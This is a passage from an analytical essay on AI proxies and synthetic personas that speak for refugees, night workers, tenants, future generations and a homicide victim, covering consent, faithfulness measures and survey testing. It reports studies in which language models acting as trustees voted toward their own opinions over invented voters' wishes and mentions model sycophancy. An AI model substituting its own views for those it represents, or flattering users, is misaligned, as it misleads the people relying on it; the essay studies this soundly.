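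A convener can compare using a persona with using none by looking at the decisions the persona changes. Suppose an agency that knows nothing about what the camps prefer would send grain to 100 of them, and a persona persuades it to send cash to 30 of those instead. If 20 of the 30 prefer cash, the persona has improved the result in 20 camps and worsened it in ten. If only 12 prefer cash, it has improved the result in 12 and worsened it in 18, and the agency would have done better without it. Nobody has measured how often Amina is right when it changes someone's mind, and its overall accuracy would not show this.

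A blank space in a needs assessment is also useful, because it shows a donor that nobody has asked the refugees. If Amina's answer fills the space, the donor may see no reason to send anyone to ask them. Albrecht accepts a version of this point, writing that more data can increase harm when people use it irresponsibly.

Participants at the workshop raised a more basic objection. SCTY reports that Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at UNHCR, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones could speak for themselves. Someone else asked in the chat, "If these avatars reflect reports we wrote, are we just talking to ourselves?"

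The two sides are partly discussing different situations: Albrecht is thinking of war zones and epidemics, and the objectors are thinking of refugees whom an agency can reach. The objectors are right about Amina's case, because UNHCR had questioned new arrivals at two border crossings into Chad as recently as September and October 2024, and the team used the results to test the persona. Albrecht's argument is stronger where fighting keeps everyone out, but a persona is also likely to go out of date fastest there.

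Some participants saw a use for personas in training, where aid workers could examine their assumptions before meeting real refugees. This use is easier to defend because nobody needs to take the persona's words as evidence of what refugees think. Abdalla is meant for this kind of practice.

Another fear raised at the workshop was that proxies will replace real participation. Albrecht's blog post about the workshop, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), warns of an "illusion of community engagement". In *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), he adds that participation is itself a right and that it builds trust in institutions. If so, even a perfectly accurate proxy would deny that right to the people it replaced.

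No one has yet measured whether agencies consult fewer refugees once they have a persona. The fear that they will is reasonable, because a persona costs a fraction of what a survey does and the UN is short of money. A convener could guard against this by fixing its budget for direct contact before it buys a persona, and by publishing how many people it consulted in the year before the purchase and the year after.

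Albrecht wants communities to have real authority over their personas, including the right to approve or change them. His paper does not report that any refugee-led body approved Amina. Its acknowledgements list researchers, students, a designer and an adviser who used to work for Doctors Without Borders, but no refugee organisation. According to SCTY, UNHCR staff and disability advocates at the workshop asked who gets to approve Amina's voice and what would happen if the community disagreed. The adviser, Liselott Hitz, replied to such concerns that the project was a demonstration meant to get these questions discussed openly. That is a good defence of showing Amina to a room of specialists, but a weaker one of a public website, where a visitor might meet Amina without hearing any of the criticism.

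### Seats for those who can never attend

Some absent parties could never answer a survey. Croce (2025), in *Chatbot Democracy*, considers whether chatbots might act as "posthuman representatives" in democratic deliberation. According to Pressly (2026), in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Croce's proposals include giving AI agents seats in assemblies on behalf of marginalized groups, and perhaps of animals and ecosystems. Researchers at UNU's institute in Macau, quoted in Albrecht's *AI Agents in Global Governance*, suggest AI proxies for future generations in climate decisions and add that AI could represent any marginalized group in this way.

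The case for using an AI proxy is strongest for future generations. Today's decisions will affect them, but they have no vote, and their few human advocates have other commitments. A proxy could attend every meeting and raise the long-term harms each time. It would not replace consultation with the people it speaks for, because they cannot be consulted before they are born.

Nobody can ask future people for permission to speak for them, or check what an AI proxy says against what they think. The proxy can only be a trustee, and its designer has to decide what future people's interests are and how much weight to give them. Suppose a flood is expected to cause £100 million of damage to a coastal town in 75 years. If the designer discounts future losses at 1% a year, preventing the flood is worth about £47 million today. At 4% a year, it is worth about £5 million. Economists and philosophers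 disagree about the right rate, so the proxy would present one side of their dispute as the views of people who do not exist yet.

The designer could publish the discount rate and show the results for several other rates. That would help the town council, but a spreadsheet could do the same without suggesting that future people had spoken.

A river has no opinions, and people disagree about what is good for it. An angler may want more fish, while an ecologist may want the dam removed even if some fish die. The designer of an AI proxy for the river has to pick one of these aims or balance them. A human guardian would face the same choice, but the council could question the guardian about it and appoint someone else.

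The proposal is much weaker for marginalized people who are alive. An assembly that can create a seat for an AI system can create one for a person. If it seats a simulated refugee but not a real one, lack of room is probably not why it excludes refugees. The exception is a group whose members would be in danger if they attended.

### Can an AI agent be a partner in deliberation?

In a draft paper for a law school workshop, Pressly argues that AI agents are unsuitable partners in democratic deliberation however capable they become. To avoid relying on the faults of current systems, Pressly imagines an ideal one called Citibot, a free, publicly owned app that discusses public questions at least as well as a person. Pressly gives several reasons why even Citibot would not be a partner.

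Citizens can recognize that they might have been in each other's position, but nobody could have been born a program. The relationship is also unequal, because a user can close or delete Citibot, which has no such power over the user. Citizens can demand reasons from one another partly because they will have to obey the law they are debating, whereas a program can be altered but not punished. Finally, citizens share a world, so a neighbour who loses an argument about parking still lives on the same street afterwards.

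These are good reasons not to treat a chatbot as a fellow citizen, but they apply less clearly to a proxy, which is supposed to pass on someone else's reasons. Pressly focuses on discussion between citizens and sets aside representatives in assemblies, while suggesting that similar difficulties would arise there. At a hearing about rents, it doesn't matter whether the new rules will bind an interpreter, because they will bind the tenant whose words the interpreter is translating. Likewise, if night workers have authorized a proxy and can correct it, a board that listens to the proxy is dealing with people who ride the buses and can come to the next meeting.

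An unauthorized persona has no such people behind it, so Pressly's objections apply to it almost in full. Future generations will live under some of the laws made today, and anyone now alive might have been born later, so future people could be partners in some sense. But they cannot demand reasons from anyone alive now, or give any.

Pressly also argues that talking to AI agents could make people worse citizens, even if they use the agents only for practice. When a tool makes an activity easier, the old way begins to seem slow, as typing on an old mobile phone does to anyone with a smartphone. Someone used to a patient and well-informed chatbot might lose patience with neighbours who ramble or won't change their minds. Relying on a chatbot to assess arguments could also weaken a person's judgement. Pressly cites an experiment in which students who wrote essays with a language model became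 less inclined to evaluate its output critically.

The evidence for this part is indirect because it comes from essay writing, which is not much like arguing with a neighbour. Pressly acknowledges studies in which AI moderators made people more tolerant of opposing views, but replies that people may tolerate a view when a machine phrases it and still not tolerate those who hold it. Pressly considers the dangers plausible but not catastrophic.

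A planning board can question an AI proxy for night workers at three in the afternoon and get a polite answer in 30 words. Real night workers may be tired and angry, and may want to talk about the canteen. If board members come to prefer the proxy, the workers will have lost something even if all its answers were right.

### Permission from one person

If a proxy speaks for one living person, only that person can normally permit it. The clearest violation is sending a comment to a public body in the name of a resident who never agreed to it. *How representative is it really?* (2023), an exchange of letters about citizens' assemblies, describes a US presidential order that responded to this risk. It directed a White House office to consider guidance or tools for dealing with mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed ones.

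Form letters, AI-written letters and false attribution are separate problems, and only false attribution necessarily involves a lack of permission. If 5,000 residents each read and sign a form letter, all of them have agreed to what it says. A resident who asks a chatbot to write a letter, reads it and sends it has agreed too. A letter that carries a resident's name without her knowledge is a fraud, even if a human wrote every word and she agrees with it.

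A public body can check for this by picking names at random and asking the people whether they sent the comments. If 60 people all say yes, the share of false names is probably below 5%, because a higher share would leave less than a 5% chance of finding none. Many people will not reply, and those whose names were misused may be harder to reach, so the true share could be higher.

Personal proxies are an intermediate case. A resident might let an app "take action on housing" and learn a month later that it has opposed a hostel on her street. She agreed to let the app act for her, but probably not to oppose the hostel. An app that showed her each comment before sending it would avoid this problem, but it would be less convenient than she wanted.

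### Words for the dead

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. Wales wrote the script after struggling to decide what to say on her own behalf. The likeness forgave Horcasitas and said the two men "could have been friends" in another life (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). The judge said he loved the video, and he imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years.

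Few conveners will have as good a claim to speak for someone as Wales had. She was Pelkey's sister, and CBS News reported that relatives and friends had sent the judge nearly 50 letters echoing the video's message. Arizona allows victims to make their statements in any digital format, as the family's lawyer told the Copper Courier. The likeness also disclosed at the start of the video that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

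Horcasitas appealed. His trial lawyer had complained to ABC News, in a report carried by WOKV, that he had no advance notice of the video and that it showed a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey. According to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026), the state and the family replied on appeal that the video was plainly the sister's work and no different from other videos at such hearings.

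On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court had no objection to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. It found the AI likeness unreliable because it presented statements his sister had imagined as coming directly from him, and it held that disclosing the use of AI did not fix this. *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the video came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

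The court objected to how the words were attributed. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing, and that this would be lawful. A planner has a similar choice. She can tell the board she expects night workers to object because taxis are expensive, and the board can ask her how she knows. If she has a persona say "I can't afford a taxi" instead, the same guess sounds like testimony.

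The case also suggests that labelling an AI likeness may not stop listeners from taking its words as the person's own. The sentencing judge knew he was watching an AI likeness, yet he said he had heard the forgiveness and felt it was "genuine". He was only one listener at an emotional hearing, and Wales says the judge mentioned the video only once in about half an hour. But weighing evidence was his profession, and a transport board is unlikely to be more careful.

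The family had asked for the maximum sentence while the likeness in the video offered forgiveness, and the judge imposed the maximum. The appeals court could not determine exactly how much the video affected the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on it and that this made the sentencing unfair. The ruling concerns a defendant's right to a fair hearing in a criminal case, so it does not bind planning boards or aid agencies.

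### Permission from a group without members

Pelkey was one identifiable person, but nobody can sign for all night-shift workers, so a convener that wants permission has to settle for less than the group's consent.

One possibility is to let individuals opt out, and in *AI Agents in Global Governance* Albrecht says that affected communities must be able to do so. A worker who gave an interview can ask the developer to delete it, but that doesn't stop the persona from talking about what night workers want, and the worker is still one of them. In Amina's case there was no interview to withdraw, because the team invented her from documents about many people. Albrecht observes that copying real people would raise harder questions about consent, but inventing a person also creates a problem, because no single individual can refuse.

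An organisation can give permission for its own members. If a hospital union agrees to a proxy, the board learns something about hospital staff but little about warehouse workers. The convener could also draw 20 night workers by lot from the rotas of several employers, pay them for their time, show them the proxy's answers and let them reject it. This panel would include people who belong to no organisation, but the other workers would not have chosen it, and it would miss anyone who works off the books.

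A government could pass a law allowing the proxy, which might settle whether the use of data is legal. But the law would not amount to the group's permission, especially when the group's dispute is with the government.

Since all of these are partial, a refusal should usually count for more than an approval. One organisation's approval doesn't mean that workers outside it have agreed, but its refusal shows that some of the people concerned reject the proxy, so the convener can no longer present it as the voice of the whole group. This does create a risk that a small faction, or an association that employers secretly fund, could block a proxy that most workers would welcome. A convener can reduce this risk by asking objectors for their reasons and whom they represent, and answering them in public. A convener that then goes ahead should at least stop claiming that the proxy speaks for the objectors.

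The convener should record who gave each permission, for which decision and until when. Suppose the record reads: "The hospital workers' union, which has 1,400 members among the city's 9,000 night workers, agrees to the use of this proxy in the bus timetable review until December." A board member can see that the other 7,600 night workers have not agreed, and that nobody has approved using the proxy in next year's pay talks.

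If the authority can't find anyone able to give even this much permission, it should keep the persona out of the meeting. The planner can still practise on it in her office and ask people in the hospital canteen the questions it suggests.

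## Deciding what counts as faithful: wishes, interests and disagreement

Before a union can agree to a proxy for night workers, it needs to know what the proxy is supposed to say. The developer could build one that repeats what the workers say they want, such as cheap fares and buses until five, or one that argues for what would serve them best over the years, which might be a smaller service with secure funding. Because night workers disagree with one another, the developer also has to decide whether the proxy will present one position or several.

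A similar choice arises in medicine when a patient can't speak. Under substituted judgment, a relative tries to make the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows what the patient wanted, the best-interest standard applies, and the relative chooses what would be best for the patient. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes both standards and cites research in which even close relatives' guesses about a patient's wishes were rarely more than 68% accurate. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the relative should follow the answer. Predicting patients' wishes more accurately helps only with the factual question.

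### Matching words, steps or outcomes

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider three definitions of a faithful proxy in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). They imagine a group that decides through a procedure such as a vote or a mediated discussion, with proxies replacing some or all of its members.

Under the strictest definition, a proxy must be as likely as the person to make each possible remark in every situation. If a nurse would open with a joke one time in ten, her proxy must too. Jarrett and colleagues train their models towards this target but consider it a poor test. It penalizes differences in style that don't affect the decision. It can also understate a problem, because small mismatches in single replies may build up over a long discussion.

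The next definition looks at one step at a time. At any point in the discussion, and under any rule for scoring what happens next, the expected score after one more step must be the same with the proxy as with the person. This is nearly as strict. If the nurse sometimes writes "night bus" and sometimes "N7", while her proxy always writes "N7", a rule that awards a point for each "night bus" will give them different expected scores, even if the board would make the same decision either way. Jarrett and colleagues prove that only a clone can pass if every possible procedure and scoring rule is allowed.

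The third definition considers only the end of the process. The proxy is faithful if the participants' expected payoffs from the final decision are the same as they would have been with the real person. (A payoff is a number for how much a participant likes the outcome.) A clone always passes this test, but so can a proxy that words things differently, as long as the wording doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Jarrett and colleagues prefer this definition and turn it into a measure:

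Representativity(π∗, π̃) = max *L*( E∗[*Q*(ω)], Ẽ[*Q*(ω)] ), taking the maximum over every τ in 𝒯 and every *Q* in 𝒬

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π∗ | How the real participants behave |
| π̃ | How the group behaves when proxies replace some or all of them |
| τ | The procedure that turns what people say into a decision |
| 𝒯 | The set of procedures under consideration |
| ω | The final outcome |
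| *Q* | A rule that gives each participant's payoff from an outcome |
| 𝒬 | The set of payoff rules under consideration |
| E∗ and Ẽ | The average over possible outcomes, with the real people and with the proxies |
| *L* | A measure of the gap between the two averages |

Despite its name, the measure is zero for a perfect proxy and rises as the proxy gets worse. Suppose the nurse rates decisions from 0 to 10. In a simple vote, the decisions average 7 when she takes part and 6.5 when her proxy does, a gap of 0.5. In a negotiation, they average 7 with her and 4 with the proxy, a gap of 3, because the proxy gives up too easily. The formula takes the largest gap, so the score is 3 if those are the only two procedures and hers is the only payoff.

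The result depends heavily on which payoff rules the developer includes. One proxy might always secure two buses a night, while another secures four half the time and none otherwise. Both average two buses, so they look equally good if the payoff is just the number of buses, but not if the rule also counts nights when the nurse is stranded.

### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on data from people in the UK who had met online in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A language model acting as mediator combined the opinions into a draft statement, each participant wrote a critique of it, and the mediator revised the draft. The data covered 1,662 of these rounds and 2,290 people.

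The team trained two models, one with one billion parameters and one with 30 billion, to write the critiques in the participants' place. It gave each model the draft, a participant's opinion on the question, and what that participant had written about other questions. The team tested the models on 462 people whose writing it had kept out of the training data.

One participant supported the wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's response agreed with the draft and added that the tax "should not be so severe as to make people leave". The smaller trained model's response only agreed with the draft. Without the training, the larger model's response misrepresented the participant by questioning why there should be such a tax at all.

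Participants' estimated payoffs from the final statement fell significantly when untrained models wrote the critiques, but fell little or not at all when trained models wrote them, even if models replaced everyone in the group. Models given only a person's demographic details predicted critiques much less well than models given the person's own past opinions and critiques, and adding demographics to those texts made hardly any difference. This is a reason to be wary of personas that developers build from an age, a job and an income.

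The result for replacing a single participant is limited evidence that a proxy is faithful. An AI judge rated the final statements about equally similar to the originals whichever model had written the replacement critique, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. A proxy can score well in a procedure that would have ignored the person too. The formula guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one.

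The participants also wrote their own opinions on each question, so the models only had to predict how someone with a known opinion would react to a draft. Another model, not the participants, estimated the payoffs. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be a firmer test, and that they built the proxies for simulation, not to replace people in real decisions.

### The right outcome for the wrong reasons

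Suppose the nurse opposes the cut to night buses because the cleaners on her ward can't afford taxis. Her proxy tells the board that night buses keep drunk people off the streets, an argument she finds insulting, and the board keeps the buses. If we judge the proxy only by whether the buses stay, it has represented her perfectly, even though it misrepresented her reasons.

Medical ethicists have debated a close parallel, software that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes one view on which respecting a patient's autonomy just means predicting their choice correctly. On another view, how the prediction is made also matters. One version holds that it should use only information that the patient would consider relevant to their preferences, or at least would not reject. A patient might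 accept a prediction based on her letters to her sister but object to one based on her postcode. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* adds that even a prediction from extensive personal data is an inference, different in kind from a preference that someone has formed, thought about and authorized for later use.

Whether a proxy's reasons matter depends partly on whether the procedure passes them on. A secret ballot records only a yes or no, but in a board meeting the reasons go into the minutes and affect later decisions. A board that kept the buses to deal with drunk passengers might next hire guards and raise fares to pay for them. Someone who favours the outcome test could reply that the test should cover the fare rise too, and then the proxy would fail. That answers the worry about harm to the nurse, but not the case where she gets everything she wanted and still objects to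 the argument made in her name. A proxy that speaks before an audience should therefore use only reasons that the people it speaks for would accept, and the simplest way to find out is to show them its arguments.

Some evidence suggests that people want more from a proxy than accuracy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, had an agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost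 none of the gap between 7.6 and 6.9. Nothing else the researchers measured explained it either, although one participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". Participants rated speaking themselves and being represented by an agent as about equally fair.

A proxy can also state the right view too weakly. Another participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled". In simulations, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's final budget came to what each represented persona wanted. In one set of 6,000 discussions, having an agent in the group brought the budget about 6.2 percentage points closer. Each extra ten words per message brought it another 0.36 points closer, so an agent that wrote 100 words instead of five would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of being represented at all. Less cooperative agents also gained influence. Two equally accurate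 proxies can therefore get very different results, so a developer who builds proxies for several groups should choose their message length and tone deliberately.

### Wishes or interests

Fulay and colleagues had language models vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans and compared delegates with trustees on two kinds of policy. Some policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, regulating abortion more strictly and increasing immigration. The others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all since surpassed by newer models.

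The researchers first asked each model for its own opinion, without assigning it a voter. As a trustee, the model scored how well a yes and a no would serve the voter, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the six scores with a standard formula from economics:

*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for whichever option has the higher total. A second version of the trustee used just one short-term and one long-term score.

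The value of α can change the vote, as in the case of a tax that would pay for night buses. A yes scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the five later periods, while a no scores 60 and then 50. If α is 1, yes wins by 340 to 310. If α is 0.5, no wins by about 108 to 98. The vote changes when α is about 0.71, and the developer can't determine from the voter's biography whether α should be above or below that number.

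On contested policies, the share of votes matching the model's own opinion was 57% among Claude Sonnet's delegates and 72% among its trustees that gave heavy weight to the long term. For GPT-4o it rose from 63% to 83%, and the other two models showed smaller increases. The change was very uneven across voters:

| Invented voters | Delegate votes matching the model's opinion | Trustee votes matching it |
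|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models' opinions on these questions leaned liberal, so it isn't surprising that Republican voters moved most. A liberal policy might serve some of them better, but the model's estimate of their interests is poor evidence of this because the same model supplied the opinion.

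On topics where experts agree, most of the models moved closer to the experts when acting as trustees. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% among the delegates to nearly 100% among the trustees. The delegates' figure is closer to the division among real Americans, so the trustees agreed more with experts but resembled the public less. However, every model's own opinion already matched the experts on these topics. The trustees may have been weighing the evidence on each voter's behalf, or they may just have been voting for what the model believed, as they did on contested policies. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations because it had no topics where the model disagreed with the experts.

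The pattern had exceptions. As trustees, both Claude models moved away from their own opinions when voting on whether employers and universities may consider race and gender to increase diversity. GPT-4o mini's agreement with economists on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, though its answers on that topic varied with the wording of the question.

### A trustee nobody elected

The best argument for a trustee is that people's stated wishes can rest on mistakes. If night workers oppose a new timetable because of a false rumour that it ends the three o'clock bus, a delegate will repeat their opposition, and they may miss out on a better service. Fulay and colleagues compare this kind of deference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear even when this harms their longer-term interests. A trustee can also answer questions that nobody has put to the group,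 where a delegate could only guess.

Edmund Burke offered the voters of Bristol his judgement and they could vote him out if they thought it was bad, but night workers cannot vote out a program that speaks for them. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of AI trustees could give the companies that make the models a great deal of power and push many separate decisions towards the same opinions.

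Delegates are also biased, as a defender of trustees might point out, since a model has to guess people's wishes and may guess badly. But the group can correct a delegate more easily. Night workers can say with authority that they don't want a four o'clock bus. If a trustee claims that the bus would be good for them over 30 years, the workers would need to dispute its forecast.

The medical order of priority seems a sensible default. It follows people's wishes where one can learn them, and turns to their interests only where one can't. A proxy can still pass on relevant facts without adding its own opinion. It could tell the board that most night workers oppose the timetable, and that many of them wrongly believe it ends the three o'clock bus. The board can then correct the rumour and ask again. This keeps the main benefit of a trustee while letting the workers decide what they want.

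### One hundred tenants

Following people's wishes is harder when they want different things. A housing association plans to replace the car park behind a block of flats with a playground. Of the 100 tenants, 60 favour the plan and 40 oppose it. Among the opponents, 25 drive to work at night and 15 expect noise under their windows. A developer could build three different proxies from the same facts:

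| Proxy | Asked once | Asked 100 times | Chance of matching a tenant picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the commonest answer | In favour | In favour every time | 60% |
| Samples an answer each time | In favour with a 60% chance | In favour about 60 times | 52% |
| Reports the split with reasons | 60 for, 40 against, and why | The same report | It gives no single answer to compare |

The proxy that gives the most common answer is right about the majority and would predict the result of a vote. But it leaves out the 40 tenants who would answer differently. The association would never learn about the night drivers, so it would not think of keeping 25 parking spaces and building a smaller playground. If that plan satisfied the drivers and kept all the original supporters, 85 tenants would favour it.

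Sampling preserves the minority view in a large simulated survey, where the association would see roughly 60% of answers in favour and 40% against. But a sampled answer matches a random tenant's only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), less often than the first proxy's answer does. A test that scores individual matches would therefore rate the first proxy higher, even though it omits the minority view.

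In a meeting, sampling is risky. Someone who asks once has a 40% chance of hearing an objection and taking it for the tenants' view. Even someone who asks five times and goes with the majority answer would get the wrong result about 32% of the time. If the program draws a new answer for every question, it may also complain about losing its parking space and then say that it has no car. The developer can prevent such contradictions by having the program keep to one tenant's views throughout, but it would still speak for only that tenant.

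Reporting the split is the most faithful option when a decision is being made, although it gives up the vivid single voice that makes personas appealing. It also needs real data. If 60% of a random sample of 25 tenants favoured the plan, the number in favour among all 100 could plausibly be between about 43 and 77, so the proxy should not claim that a majority supports it. And a count doesn't show how much each person has at stake. A night driver might lose her job if she loses her parking space, while a supporter may only mildly prefer a playground.

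A proxy for an organisation raises the same problem. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) argues in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that a model of a collective has to combine its members' views without erasing their differences. Gudiño-Rosero built an agent for each Swiss lawmaker from their parliamentary record, rather than one voice for each party. Agents from the same party then deliberated, to see whether the resulting statements covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications do.

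### Representing arguments instead of people

Another option is to represent tenants' arguments instead of the tenants themselves. In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) propose this for political institutions. They define a discourse as a set of concepts and assumptions that people use to make sense of an issue, including assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to each other. In debates about crime, for example, one discourse treats offenders as people who calculate gains and losses, which leads to deterrence, while another emphasizes the social causes of crime, which leads to social policy.

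Dryzek and Niemeyer would give each relevant discourse a hearing, however many people hold it. They argue that policies improve when critics can criticize them from every direction, and that a group that already leans one way tends to become more extreme as its members talk. They also see a use for a position that nobody holds, like the one taken by the devil's advocate who once argued against candidates for sainthood. In the housing case, the 15 tenants worried about noise would get as full a hearing as the 60 who want a playground.

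They also make a moral argument. One person often holds several discourses, and a vote forces her to suppress some of them. A government employee may prefer one party on moral grounds but vote for its rival because she fears for her job. If a forum represents discourses, both of her concerns can enter the discussion.

Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using Q methodology to find the discourses. Researchers collect things people say about an issue and choose 35 to 60 statements. Participants sort these from "most agree" to "most disagree", and factor analysis, a statistical technique, is used to find a small number of typical ways of sorting them. Each participant then gets a score for how closely their sorting matches each type. In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, this produced three discourses: a disappointed commitment to democracy, regret for the Soviet Union, and support for economic development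 under a disciplined autocracy. A public relations manager matched the first discourse most closely, scoring 70 out of 100. She would be a natural choice to speak for it in what Dryzek and Niemeyer call a Chamber of Discourses.

Someone who represents a discourse isn't a delegate, because discussion can change the discourse. Dryzek and Niemeyer instead require representatives to keep speaking in terms that make sense within the discourse, and to justify any change of mind in those terms. An environmentalist who begins by defending nature for its own sake and ends up talking only about tourist income would probably fail this test.

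The weak point is authorization, because social scientists end up choosing who speaks. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest writing up each discourse in plain language for citizens to check, and letting the people who match it best choose their own representative. Giving every discourse equal time also hides how many people hold it, so the housing association would still need a survey to learn whether most tenants want the playground.

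The idea suits language models in some ways, because a program that sets out the case for parking makes a more modest claim than one that says "I am a tenant and I need my car". Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* models agents on the ways of reasoning found in real citizens' assemblies, to test whether the agents can supply perspectives that a small forum lacks.

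In a pilot reported in *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) took survey answers from members of real citizens' assemblies and sorted them into five clusters for each topic, according to the considerations people found important. Flechtner turned each cluster into a written profile of values, and language models played these profiles in 60 discussions on three topics. The profiles did not mention policy preferences, so the models had to infer those preferences from the values.

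The agents started further apart than the human members had, perhaps because each one spoke for the typical view of a cluster and none held a mixture of views. In the human assemblies, discussion brought people closer together on considerations, and more so on policies. The agents moved closer on considerations, softening the reasons that defined their profiles, but their agreement on policies hardly changed. Under Dryzek and Niemeyer's rule, an agent that changes its reasons like this would have to justify the change to people who hold the original view.

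Flechtner describes the pilot as diagnostic, and it covered only two models. Its agents talked to one another for two rounds, so it offers little evidence about an agent that presents one argument to a human board and then stops. That narrower use looks safer for the housing association. The program could set out the arguments about parking, noise and play space in words checked by the tenants who hold them, and leave any bargaining to the tenants.

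## Testing the proxy against what people say

Once a developer has decided what a proxy should state, someone has to check that it does so correctly. If the proxy estimates what people want, the direct way to check is to ask some of those people the same questions and compare the answers. A supplier's claim that its product is "90% accurate" means little to a convener who doesn't know which questions the supplier asked, who answered them and how well a simple guess would have done.

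Suppose the transport authority's proxy now gives percentages. The planner enters a proposal, and the program estimates the share of night workers who would support it. Before the board sees any of these figures, the authority and the hospital workers' union could test the proxy in five steps:

1. Write questions that the model cannot have seen, and record the proxy's answers before anyone asks the workers.
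2. Put the same questions, in the same words, to a random sample of night workers.
3. Compare the proxy's error with the error of a simple guess.
4. Repeat the comparison for each subgroup that the decision affects.
5. Run every question many times, and on more than one model.

### Questions the model has not seen

Language models learn from text that includes published polls, so a model that correctly reports a president's approval rating may only be reproducing a published figure. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that synthetic respondents came within about 4 percentage points on Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly, but did badly on less familiar questions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a similar pattern, with errors of about 2 points on much-polled questions and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Verasight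 sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But it also published the results that favour the simulation, so that motive does not easily explain the contrast between old and new questions.

Rewording a question doesn't make it new to the model. Pollsters have asked for decades whether cities should spend more on public transport, and a model can answer from those surveys. It has less evidence about whether a worker would give up the two o'clock bus for one at ten past three that stops at the hospital. If the proxy can search the web or retrieve documents, the testers also need to make sure that it can't find the answers there. The easiest safeguard is to record the proxy's answers before the interviews begin. For example, the authority can give the union a file of the answers on Monday and start interviewing on Tuesday.

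Who writes the questions also matters, because a developer will be tempted to choose ones that the proxy handles well. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* used questions from researchers across the polling and market research community. Verasight put them to 2,000 American adults and to a matched synthetic sample, which failed to reproduce the human pattern of answers on both political and non-political topics. In the bus test, the union could write half the questions. Most should be about preferences, since a good score on facts, like Ask Amina's 16 out of 20, is little evidence that a proxy can accurately report what people want.

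### Real answers from the same group

The people who answer must belong to the group that the proxy claims to speak for, so a general survey of the city is unsuitable. A show of hands at a union meeting about buses is also unsuitable, because those who attend probably care more about buses than most night workers do. The authority could draw names from employers' rotas, as it would for a panel that approves the proxy.

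Human surveys also have errors. Verasight estimates that roughly 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview, and people who respond may differ from people who don't. Random sampling adds more error. If opinion among night workers is evenly divided, the standard error for a random sample of 100 is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points, and the average error is about 0.8 times that. Even a perfect proxy would therefore seem wrong by about 4 points on a typical question. The gap would be nearly 6 points with 50 workers and a little over 1 with 1,000.

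The authority can use this to spot results that are too good. If a supplier compared its proxy with only 50 people and reports an average error of 2 points across many evenly divided questions, that error is smaller than even a perfect proxy should show. The developer most likely adjusted the proxy to fit those 50 people's answers.

The testers should also ask some workers the same questions again two weeks later. People change their minds, misread questions and pick almost at random when they don't care. If only 80% of the repeated answers match, nobody can expect a program to match individual workers much more often than that.

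### A guess that costs nothing

A proxy's error should be compared with the error of a simple guess, since the convener could always have guessed instead. Suppose the authority wants to replace the half-hourly night bus with a service that passengers book by phone. A citywide survey finds 45% support, and the proxy estimates 62% support among night workers. The true figure for night workers is 30%, so the proxy is off by 32 points, while a guess based on the citywide survey would have been off by 15.

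| Source of the estimate | Estimated support among night workers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | 62% | 32 points |
| The average for the whole city | 45% | 15 points |
| The true figure | 30% | None |

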